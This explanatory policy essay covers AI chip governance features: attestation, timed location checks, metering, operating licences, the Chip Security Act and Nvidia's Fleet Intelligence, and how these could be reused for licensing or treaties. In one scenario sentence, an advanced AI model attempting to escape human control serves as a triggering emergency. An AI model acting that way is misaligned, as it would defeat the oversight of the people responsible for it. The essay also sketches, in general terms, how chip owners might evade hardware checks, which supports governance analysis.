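# Repurposing AI chip governance features: from export control to licensing, treaties and sanctions

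## What the chip features do and what reusing them means

An AI accelerator, usually called an AI chip in policy writing, is a processor for the arithmetic that neural networks need in bulk, mostly multiplying large matrices. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, such as the H100 and the later Blackwell generation. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip, its firmware or its enclosure that serves a policy purpose by reporting on or restricting the chip's use. The first of these mechanisms serve US export control. Nvidia is developing location checks alongside its opt-in Fleet Intelligence software, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require such checks on exported chips. Researchers have proposed other uses, from licensing domestic AI developers to verifying a treaty. Whether the features suit those uses depends largely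 on how they work.

Governments look to chips because computing power is the one input to AI that they can count. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that developers of the most capable models use chips in very large numbers, often more than 100,000 H100s, and that a handful of firms dominate the supply. High-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips in 2023, so a rule about them barely affects other electronics. Most of these suppliers are in the United States or allied countries. This is convenient for Washington but creates a problem for reuse, because every other government would have to rely on a control point that it does not hold.

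### Identity and attestation

A chip first has to prove which chip it is. Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key held in the chip, that an outsider can check. Nvidia documents its own version only in outline, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the procedure on the H100 from drivers, patents and intercepted messages. It runs roughly like this:

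1. During manufacture Nvidia fuses a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into the silicon. A chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. At start-up the chip authenticates its firmware, then mixes the fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key.
3. The verifier, meaning the party that receives and judges the evidence, collects the five certificates in the chain. It swaps in its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
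4. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier fetches the approved fingerprints from Nvidia and compares. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in its expected state.

Nvidia is involved in nearly every step of attestation. Its *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that makes the final comparison, though customers can run a local verifier instead. Trust in the whole procedure depends on a root key, whose holder can approve identities, including false ones.

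Nvidia sells attestation for confidential computing, in which a customer who rents a GPU wants protection from the machine's operator. In governance uses, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and unlimited time. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its connections, so a good record in the cloud market is weak evidence that attestation would withstand a determined owner.

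### Location by timed reply

Attestation does not reveal where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Location verification adds a clock. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the round-trip time (RTT). If signals travel no faster than v, the chip's distance d from the server obeys

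d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip of 1 ms therefore allows a distance of up to about 100 km, and a round trip of 10 ms allows up to about 1,000 km.

The verifier learns that the chip is somewhere within a circle around a landmark, but not its address and sometimes not even its country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. A reply that reached a Gdańsk landmark after one millisecond could have come from either. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because the chip must be where their circles overlap.

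Real networks make the circles larger because packets can take indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York via Stockholm and Munich, when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Even with no other delay, the round trip would take about 110 ms, and a circle with a radius of 11,050 km covers more than half of the Earth's surface. The method is therefore not much use unless the landmarks are close to the chips.

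An owner who delays the replies only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and a regulator can treat a chip as being in a forbidden country unless the timing shows otherwise. Faster replies are more worrying, because a radio link can carry signals faster than fibre and make the chip seem closer than it is. Setting v to the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, because no signal can travel faster, but a round-trip time of 1 ms then allows a distance of up to 150 km. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS also expected that chips near a landmark would often reply too slowly to confirm that they were nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases. And if the owner can extract the chip's secret key and load it into another device beside the landmark, the timing no longer shows where the chip is.

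GPS would be far more precise than timed replies, but researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre. Timed replies are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the firmware work at under $1 million and a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They add that the method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it misses diversion in transit. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, stressed that the check reveals nothing about what the customer does with the chip, a limit he counted as a virtue.

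### Metering

That would require metering, which means recording how much computation a chip has done in a form an outsider can check. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a chip could record, including uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to memory or to other chips, electrical energy, and clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor). Clock cycles are easy to count and hard to falsify, but they measure how long the chip was busy and only indirectly what it did. Traffic between chips is a better sign that many of them are training one model together.

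The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, data traffic and power, according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND, summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the readings to serve as evidence, a designer has to protect the counters from tampering by the chip's owner and have the chip sign the readings.

A verifier can still learn very little from one chip's reading. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years for that, so a run of this size always uses thousands of chips. The verifier has to know which chips took part before adding up their readings, because a developer could report accurate readings from half the chips and so report only half the training run.

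### Operating licences

Attestation, location checks and metering only produce information. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one stops or slows down. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such licences for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew each licence's key.

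In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the issuer signs a short digital licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. It rejects licences for other chips, and it rejects old serial numbers so that nobody can use a licence twice. A meter then counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced performance until a new licence arrives. Intel On Demand sets a commercial precedent by selling customers licences to unlock functions of a processor they already own.

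The issuer can withdraw permission by declining to renew a licence, without sending a shutdown command. This is one form of revocation, the withdrawal of a chip's permission or support after its sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes a licence for particular high-risk actions, such as a very large training run, from one that the chip requires for any use at all, and calls the latter in effect a remote off-switch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on a report of the chip's activity or location, so a location check that cannot stop a chip by itself would determine whether the chip runs. It also suggests that firmware updates might add such licences to chips already in use.

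### Three objectives and five kinds of change

Export control concerns what happens to goods after they leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald divide this into end-location (whether the chip is still where the seller said it would be), end-user (who has it) and end-use (what it is used for). Timed replies establish the first but give only weak evidence of the other two. Under domestic licensing, a state requires developers in its territory to report large training runs or get permission for them. This is distinct from an operating licence, although a regulator could use one to enforce the requirement. Treaty verification means checking that states keep to an agreed limit, using methods they all trust.

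Moving a feature from one objective to another can leave the code untouched. Suppose that US officials use timed replies to check whether a Malaysian company's GPUs are still in Malaysia. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the same protocol could check whether a declared data centre still holds its declared chips. But American companies would now be among those under scrutiny, and Beijing would have to trust whoever ran the landmarks. Reuse may change any of five things:

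| | Export control | Domestic licensing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is the chip where, and with whom, the export terms allow? | How large was the training run, and did the developer have permission? | Is each state within the agreed limit? |
| Who is checked | Foreign buyers and resellers | Developers at home | All the parties, including the state whose firms designed the chips |
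| Who is the verifier | The exporting state, or the vendor on its behalf | A national regulator | A body or procedure that every party accepts |
| What follows from a bad answer | Investigation, penalties, an end to supply | A fine or a refusal of permission | Consultation, inspection or withdrawal from the treaty |
| Who can alter the rules | The exporting state and the vendor | The national legislature and regulator | The parties together |

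Changing who is checked also changes how strong the hardware must be. Using categories from CNAS, IAPS matches domestic regulation with opponents who spend little and fear being caught. It matches export control with companies that spend more but still want to stay hidden, and treaty verification and the hardest export cases with opponents who spend heavily and do not mind being caught. The last match is debatable, because a government that cheats on a limit it signed would normally want to hide it. But that government would still have a state's resources, and the chips would be on its own soil.

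The power to alter the rules is the least visible of the five items in the table. It matters most on a programmable platform, where signed updates can change what a feature does after the chip is sold, so whoever holds the signing key could also change the other four items.

### Function creep and open extension

Critics often call the gradual use of a system beyond its approved purposes "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defined it more exactly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, the change must alter what kind of thing the system does, not just expand it, and must also pass for more of the same. Koops uses this point to distinguish function creep from innovation, because people object both to the change itself and to the failure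 to acknowledge that it needed discussion.

A chip vendor might first flag GPUs that have moved to a forbidden country. Later it might stop sending firmware updates to flagged GPUs, and later still to any GPU that misses a scheduled reply. Each step looks like slightly better enforcement, but together they turn a reporting system into a permission system. A legislature could reach the same result openly by naming the new purpose, debating it and passing a law before anyone used the feature that way. That would be an authorised extension, and people could oppose it on its merits. However, Koops's definition does not settle whose authorisation counts. A use that Congress has openly approved is probably not creep in the United States, but a buyer in Jakarta had no vote on it and may see little difference.

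An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features, and that we should expect repurposing from the start. If that is right, a promise of restraint at the time of sale is worth little unless the design or the law backs it.

CNAS would use the chip mechanisms for export control first and apply them to treaties and other rules later. Avellar and Grunewald likewise see export enforcement as a chance to test tools for future agreements. Others argue that rival governments will never accept evidence from features that Washington imposed and an American company controls, however well the features work. Some also worry that once somebody can withhold permission for a chip to run, that power may be used on chip owners for sanctions, surveillance and the enforcement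 of vendors' commercial terms. Even supporters of the mechanisms disagree about whether to build one programmable platform for all these purposes or separate mechanisms that can each do only one job.

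## What the United States and Nvidia are deploying for export control

Congress and Nvidia are each developing a system for catching smuggled AI chips. So far, neither system can stop a chip from running. But the draft law would let the Commerce Department ask for more later, and within a year Nvidia's software has gone from an optional maintenance tool to a requirement for some foreign customers.

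### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His Democratic co-sponsor, Bill Foster, has also planned a separate bill on operating licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Act on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the Act's supporters discuss smuggling and keeping American chips from China, but not licensing American developers or verifying a treaty.

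Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

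On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said that the Act and two related bills had changed very little. By that date, the negotiators had not released the text and Congress had not voted on the package.

Huizenga (2026) set out a detailed version of the measure on 28 June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and offered it for the House defence bill. The final clauses may differ, because lawmakers circulated revised texts in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Eastland briefly describes the final measure as a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June draft.

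### What Commerce would have to require

The June amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". The rule would cover data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary processors or network switches.

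Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all of the chips;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

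The amendment's "attestations" are statements by a company's managers and involve no secret key in a chip. If Commerce accepts audits, a seller could comply by sending someone to count the chips. That might catch smugglers well enough, but it would leave no technical system that a licensing regime or a treaty could reuse.

The timetable is short at first and then runs for several years:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce does |
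|---|---|
| At once | Starts to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Reports its plans to Congress |
| 270 days | Publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Issues the final rule |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 years | Reviews whether to add "enhanced" mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after a review | May require the enhancements on chips exported or transferred from then on |

The final rule may also require companies to tell Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, once they have had reasonable time to check or repair it. If the mechanism uses timed replies, this could cause many false alarms near borders, because IAPS expected that even chips close to a landmark would often reply slowly.

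Buyers might get looser export controls in return, because Commerce's report must include any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that have the mechanisms. The amendment also lets Commerce vary the requirements by region and company, on grounds that include "foreign policy objectives". For example, Commerce could accept an annual audit from a cloud company in Germany but require timed replies from one in Malaysia.

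### Clauses that limit reuse and clauses that allow it

The amendment's list of limits begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to". Three of the limits are relevant to reuse. The first covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The second covers location checks that require physical changes to hardware, and the third covers any application of the requirements to chips in the United States.

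The amendment defines a "destination of concern" as either a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or "any other country determined by the Secretary". It sets no test for adding countries, so the list could grow. Naming a country would not in itself make it illegal to ship chips there, because the mechanism is meant to detect illegal diversion. But Commerce also decides which shipments need a licence. In November 2026 it began requiring one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

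Commerce could also collect much more information than it needs to control smuggling. The basic duty requires only finding out whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The amendment lets Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip. Officials with other aims would find this record useful, although export-control confidentiality law restricts who may see it.

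The yearly reviews leave the most room for new requirements. Commerce must consider ways to prevent tampering, and it may also consider any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It may then require any enhancement it judges appropriate. The only direct instruction about the content of enhancements is to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

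The list of limits would not clearly stop the Secretary from requiring kill switches. Because to "direct" someone is to order them, the list's opening words only prevent the Act from being read as an order to require kill switches. They do not forbid the Secretary from choosing to require them, as the wording "the Secretary may not require" would.

If a review in 2029 recommended that any exported chip slow down after missing three location checks, the Secretary could choose whether to require this. The clause on enhancements allows that choice without an order from Congress. The list also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so the department could instead try to use existing export law, for instance by making the feature a condition of an export licence.

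A chipmaker could reasonably reply that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches and geofencing if it had meant to leave them to the Secretary's discretion. But the company might struggle to get a court to hear that argument, because the amendment carries over a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

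The limit on chips inside the United States is firmer, though it begins with the same words. The amendment's power to require mechanisms applies only to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, and the Secretary has no similar discretion here. A regulator who wanted the same checks on American data centres would need another law. The record-keeping clause refers to covered chips in general, while the clauses around it refer to exported ones, but the power to demand information for the record covers only exports and transfers abroad.

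### Fleet Intelligence, from maintenance to audits

In December 2025, without waiting for the Act, Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators could install themselves to spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts in their GPUs. The software could read data but not change how a GPU operated. Nvidia added that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The announcement did not mention export control.

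At about the same time, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location check, which would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. People familiar with the technology described it as a way to keep chips out of countries under export bans. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which may be why the company preferred to talk about uptime. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the software can only monitor GPUs, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off one found in China.

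Nvidia made the product, by then called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026 and still did not mention export control. Later versions were more useful to auditors. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.4 added support for older chips such as the A100, and version 1.5 let customers request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia.

In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Participation otherwise remained voluntary. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so a provider that refused to enrol would miss out on both. The report came while Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia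 customer, was under US investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China, which it denied.

On 30 November, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI computing power. The stated aim was now to help customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It gave no timetable or exact method for checking location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted, and disclosed no penalties for refusal, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

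### What the software records and who sees it

Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program that runs on each of the customer's servers. The agent records power, temperature, memory and GPU utilization, along with the health of the links between GPUs. It also keeps an inventory of hardware and software versions. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

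The agent sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer views the results on a dashboard. Once a day, or on request, the agent also runs much the same attestation procedure that Nvidia sells for confidential computing, with Nvidia again as the verifier.

It is less clear who sees a chip's location. Nvidia's November statement says the customer verifies it for an audit, while TechRadar says Nvidia does. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, but the rest of the data already goes to servers Nvidia controls. A customer would therefore have to rely on Nvidia's policies about what its staff may look at and what they may pass on to the US government.

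According to Nvidia, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company did not say how many are outside the United States. A single leading AI developer may use that many GPUs. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

Coverage is also weakest for older chips, whose smuggling is best documented. In May, Fleet Intelligence could attest only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced shipments between 2022 and 2025 that included the older A100s and H100s. The H100 can produce attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence was not using them in May. For A100s and H100s, an auditor would have to trust an inventory compiled by software on the owner's server.

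### Whether tracking is feasible

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. The objection about testing was fair, because timed replies depend on real networks and no public trial has shown how often they would produce a useful result across thousands of data centres.

The claim that location verification is infeasible is much harder to defend. TRT World reported that, according to security specialists, verification need not compromise the chip or the customer's confidentiality. The June amendment requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and it allows audits, so the law would still be workable if timed replies failed. Nvidia is also now promoting its own tool to Congress as a way to verify where chips are.

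Nvidia has shown less in public than that promotion suggests. The release notes up to version 1.6 do not describe a location check. The closest entry, in version 1.5, concerns delays in the data that agents send to Nvidia, which the company says helps with performance and troubleshooting. Nvidia may have built the check and left it out of the notes, or it may be relying partly on what customers declare. It has published no figures on how accurately the software can locate a chip.

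A simpler problem is that a smuggler will not install the agent. The software can help honest customers show that they still have their chips, and it may expose a dishonest one when chips that Nvidia sold never appear on a dashboard or disappear from it. Someone then has to compare the inventory with sales records and visit the site. This is useful for enforcement, but it falls far short of a chip that can prove its location against its owner's wishes.

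### Whether this was function creep

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool, then became a condition of preferred status in one region and later a requirement for a whole class of foreign customers. The software hardly had to change; the main difference was that those customers could no longer refuse it. This looks like function creep, but it doesn't fully fit Koops's definition. He requires the change to be hard to perceive, and Nvidia announced the last step in a press release. If TRT World's sources were right, the company also had smuggling in mind from the beginning.

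No legislature approved that change, so it was not an authorised extension either. Nvidia could make the change alone because it controls the supply of chips its customers want. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

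The next extension may cover how customers use their chips. Location checks do not show who is renting a GPU, and in November Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide. Fleet Intelligence already records how heavily each GPU is used, which is a step towards metering, but it does not identify the tenant or the model. The signed measurements cover only the chip's firmware and configuration, so an owner who altered the agent could still send false usage figures.

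## The case for starting with export control and extending later

Supporters of a staged approach would start with export control because it already gives governments and chipmakers a reason to begin building chips that outsiders can trust. They expect that a treaty or a licensing regime will one day need such chips, and that building them will take years. They would start there even though Fleet Intelligence cannot yet prove a chip's location if the owner wants to hide it, and the Chip Security Act might lead to nothing more technical than an annual audit.

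### What export control would pay for

The first argument for starting with export control is that the Commerce Department has leverage over chipmakers because it controls their access to foreign markets. No treaty limits AI development, and the executive order that required American developers to report large training runs is no longer in force, so neither can oblige a chipmaker to redesign its products. In January 2024 CNAS proposed that Commerce promise to keep certain markets open to chipmakers that built specified security features. For example, Commerce might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or ease its policy on sales to lower-risk customers in China. The companies would fund the research themselves in return for sales they would otherwise lose.

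CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* repeated the idea in December 2024 and listed features that would exempt a chip from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain, in which exporters could sell additional chips, up to an existing limit of 1,700, only if those chips had a "High Security" certification. The certification might involve location checks and metering, and a licensing regime or a treaty would also need metering.

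Deployment would then test the hardware. CNAS describes three stages. Chipmakers would first use firmware to add an early operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. They would then make the hardware tamper-evident, so that opening it left permanent traces an inspector could find. Finally, they would try to make it tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections. Each stage would be useful while engineers worked on the next, and they would learn what still needed fixing from smugglers' attempts to defeat it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

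Officials would also learn from enforcing export controls. Avellar and Grunewald cite three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors charged in 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the company should name its representatives beforehand, and that inspectors should check their credentials on arrival and confirm that the equipment runs. Inspectors enforcing a treaty could easily face the same kind of deception.

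Avellar and Grunewald's own proposals would also create institutions that a later treaty could adapt. They want a central registry of chips and their owners, and accredited private auditors to make up for the Commerce Department's small enforcement staff. Officials could pick a chip from the registry at random and give its owner a day or two to send it to the nearest US embassy or consulate. A treaty would have to change some of the details, since China would be very unlikely to send its chips to a US embassy. But Avellar and Grunewald think this trial run is worthwhile even if no agreement follows, because it would strengthen export enforcement immediately. They add that smuggling makes a later agreement harder to verify, because smuggled chips are hard to track or recover.

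### How long a feature takes to spread

An early start is valuable because nobody can replace every AI chip at once. Suppose that every new chip has some protective hardware from today, and that owners replace a quarter of their chips each year. If they always retire the oldest chips first, 90% of the fleet will have the feature after 3.6 years. If they retire chips of all ages at random, some of the discarded chips will already have the feature, and the share of the fleet that has it after t years is

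1 − 0.75ᵗ

This takes eight years to reach 90%. Owners usually have more reason to retire old chips than new ones, so the real figure would probably be closer to four years than eight. If governments waited for a treaty before starting development, CNAS's estimate would bring the total to at least five years.

Replacing broken chips does little to speed up the feature's spread. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of failures. At that rate, it would take about 500 years to replace 90% of the chips. The feature therefore spreads only as fast as owners choose to upgrade, and they might upgrade more slowly if a treaty restricted the supply of new chips.

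The feature would spread faster in a growing fleet. If owners retired a random quarter of their old chips each year while the total number of chips doubled annually, the feature would reach 90% of chips in about 2.3 years. An early start would still matter because the remaining 10% could be a large number of chips. A fleet of one million would have grown to about five million, and about 500,000 of those would lack the feature. That is enough for several training clusters of the size that leading developers use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes that an international body register the older chips and watch for secret stockpiles.

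The wait applies only to features that need new hardware. Chipmakers could use firmware to add location checks that time a chip's replies, and developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Narrow-purpose verification devices installed in data centres may also make it unnecessary to replace chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes such a scheme and estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If these devices worked well, putting features in chips early would bring less benefit.

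Export control also has to put the feature into the chips that later uses would cover. A treaty would need to cover American data centres, but the June amendment covers only chips that leave the country. CNAS proposes building the mechanisms into every data-centre AI chip of a type subject to export control, and American companies buy many of the same models. It says the features "need not be used immediately", so a chipmaker could sell one design everywhere and leave the feature switched off in the United States. This would probably be cheaper than making two versions.

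### From export customers to a treaty

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives a detailed scenario for this transition. The eventual goal is a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor, which can check what the chip does and, if its rules require, restrict it. The scenario starts with a cruder setup that uses existing confidential-computing features and custom network cards, protected by locks, seals and security cameras.

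In the scenario, the US government first requires this system for some "validated end users", foreign data-centre operators it has approved to receive controlled chips. The scenario relied on a January 2025 export-control framework that the Trump administration dropped a few months later. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds now applies to a similar group of customers, but it uses monitoring software instead of secure hardware.

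Then an emergency occurs, such as a serious case of misuse or an attempt by an advanced model to escape human control. The major governments want to restrain their AI industries, but each wants evidence that the others are doing the same. They might agree, for example, that nobody will start a training run above a certain size without international approval. They extend the system, which export customers already use, to the leading developers' data centres, and then to other data centres in case a developer is running a secret project there.

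China and other rivals would have had no say in the original design, and no international inspectors would have watched the factories. In the scenario, the system "would of course not be entirely trustworthy", but the governments rely on it temporarily because they have nothing better. Meanwhile, the manufacturer shares its design documents and source code, foreign experts question each design choice, and laboratories take sample components apart to check that they match the documents. A new international body registers powerful chips and oversees the factories that make them.

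The last step is a jointly reviewed successor design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could modify an existing design, develop a new one together, or have each bloc supply its own version of the critical parts so that no bloc has to trust another's. They doubt commercial designs will be secure enough, because chipmakers plan for less determined attackers, rush to release products before competitors, and often tie security features closely to their other proprietary systems. Reviewers might be able to approve existing software and processor designs, but the enclosure would be harder to check and might need a new joint design.

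This weakens the argument based on early installation. If the successor needs a new enclosure that engineers cannot fit to servers already in use, its rollout across the fleet has to start over. Governments might then depend for four years or more on a design they had accepted only as a stopgap. The registry and the inspectors' experience would be easier to carry over than the hardware.

### The route through domestic licensing

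A government could also extend the features at home before any treaty exists. CNAS suggested in December 2024 that the features could help enforce the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, then still in force. A developer's chips would report how much computation a training run had used, so the developer would not have to reveal sensitive code or data. Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's Democratic co-sponsor, has proposed operating licences alongside location checks for export control, according to a summary of the conference *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*.

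Other proposals would have the same hardware serve both purposes from the start. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, describes chips that would let a developer prove that its model had passed certain safety tests and would make wide export of chips safer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the hardware could limit how many chips an owner can connect, if the risks warranted and regulations authorised it.

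Less secure hardware can be enough for domestic rules, because a regulator can send inspectors to an American data centre and take its owner to court. The flexible-guarantee proposal therefore lists domestic regulation among the uses for less secure versions. But these legal powers also make the hardware less necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, without any new technology.

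*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with domestic limits and then trying to make them international. Under one of its options, companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they published. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the figures. Meters in the chips could give the auditors data that company staff could not edit, but the plan does not depend on the meters.

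IFP worries that limits on American companies alone would put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues reply that the limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. If they are right, the United States could regulate its own developers without first finding a way to verify what China does, so it would have less need to deploy chip features quickly.

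### Demand for tools to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for humans to control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By the next day, the statement had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

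The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology think such tools are missing. It is weaker evidence for building them through export control, since it mentions neither chips nor export rules. It also does not call for a pause, and the signatories disagree about what they want, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

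In its reply to the letter, IFP argued that governments often will not enter into an agreement until they have a way to verify it. Without better technology, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and a plan to slow AI development could become a plan to stop it. Tim Fist of IFP told the Center for Humane Technology that seismic monitoring had enabled the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in this way. But that treaty has never entered into force, so a way to verify an agreement may be necessary but not sufficient.

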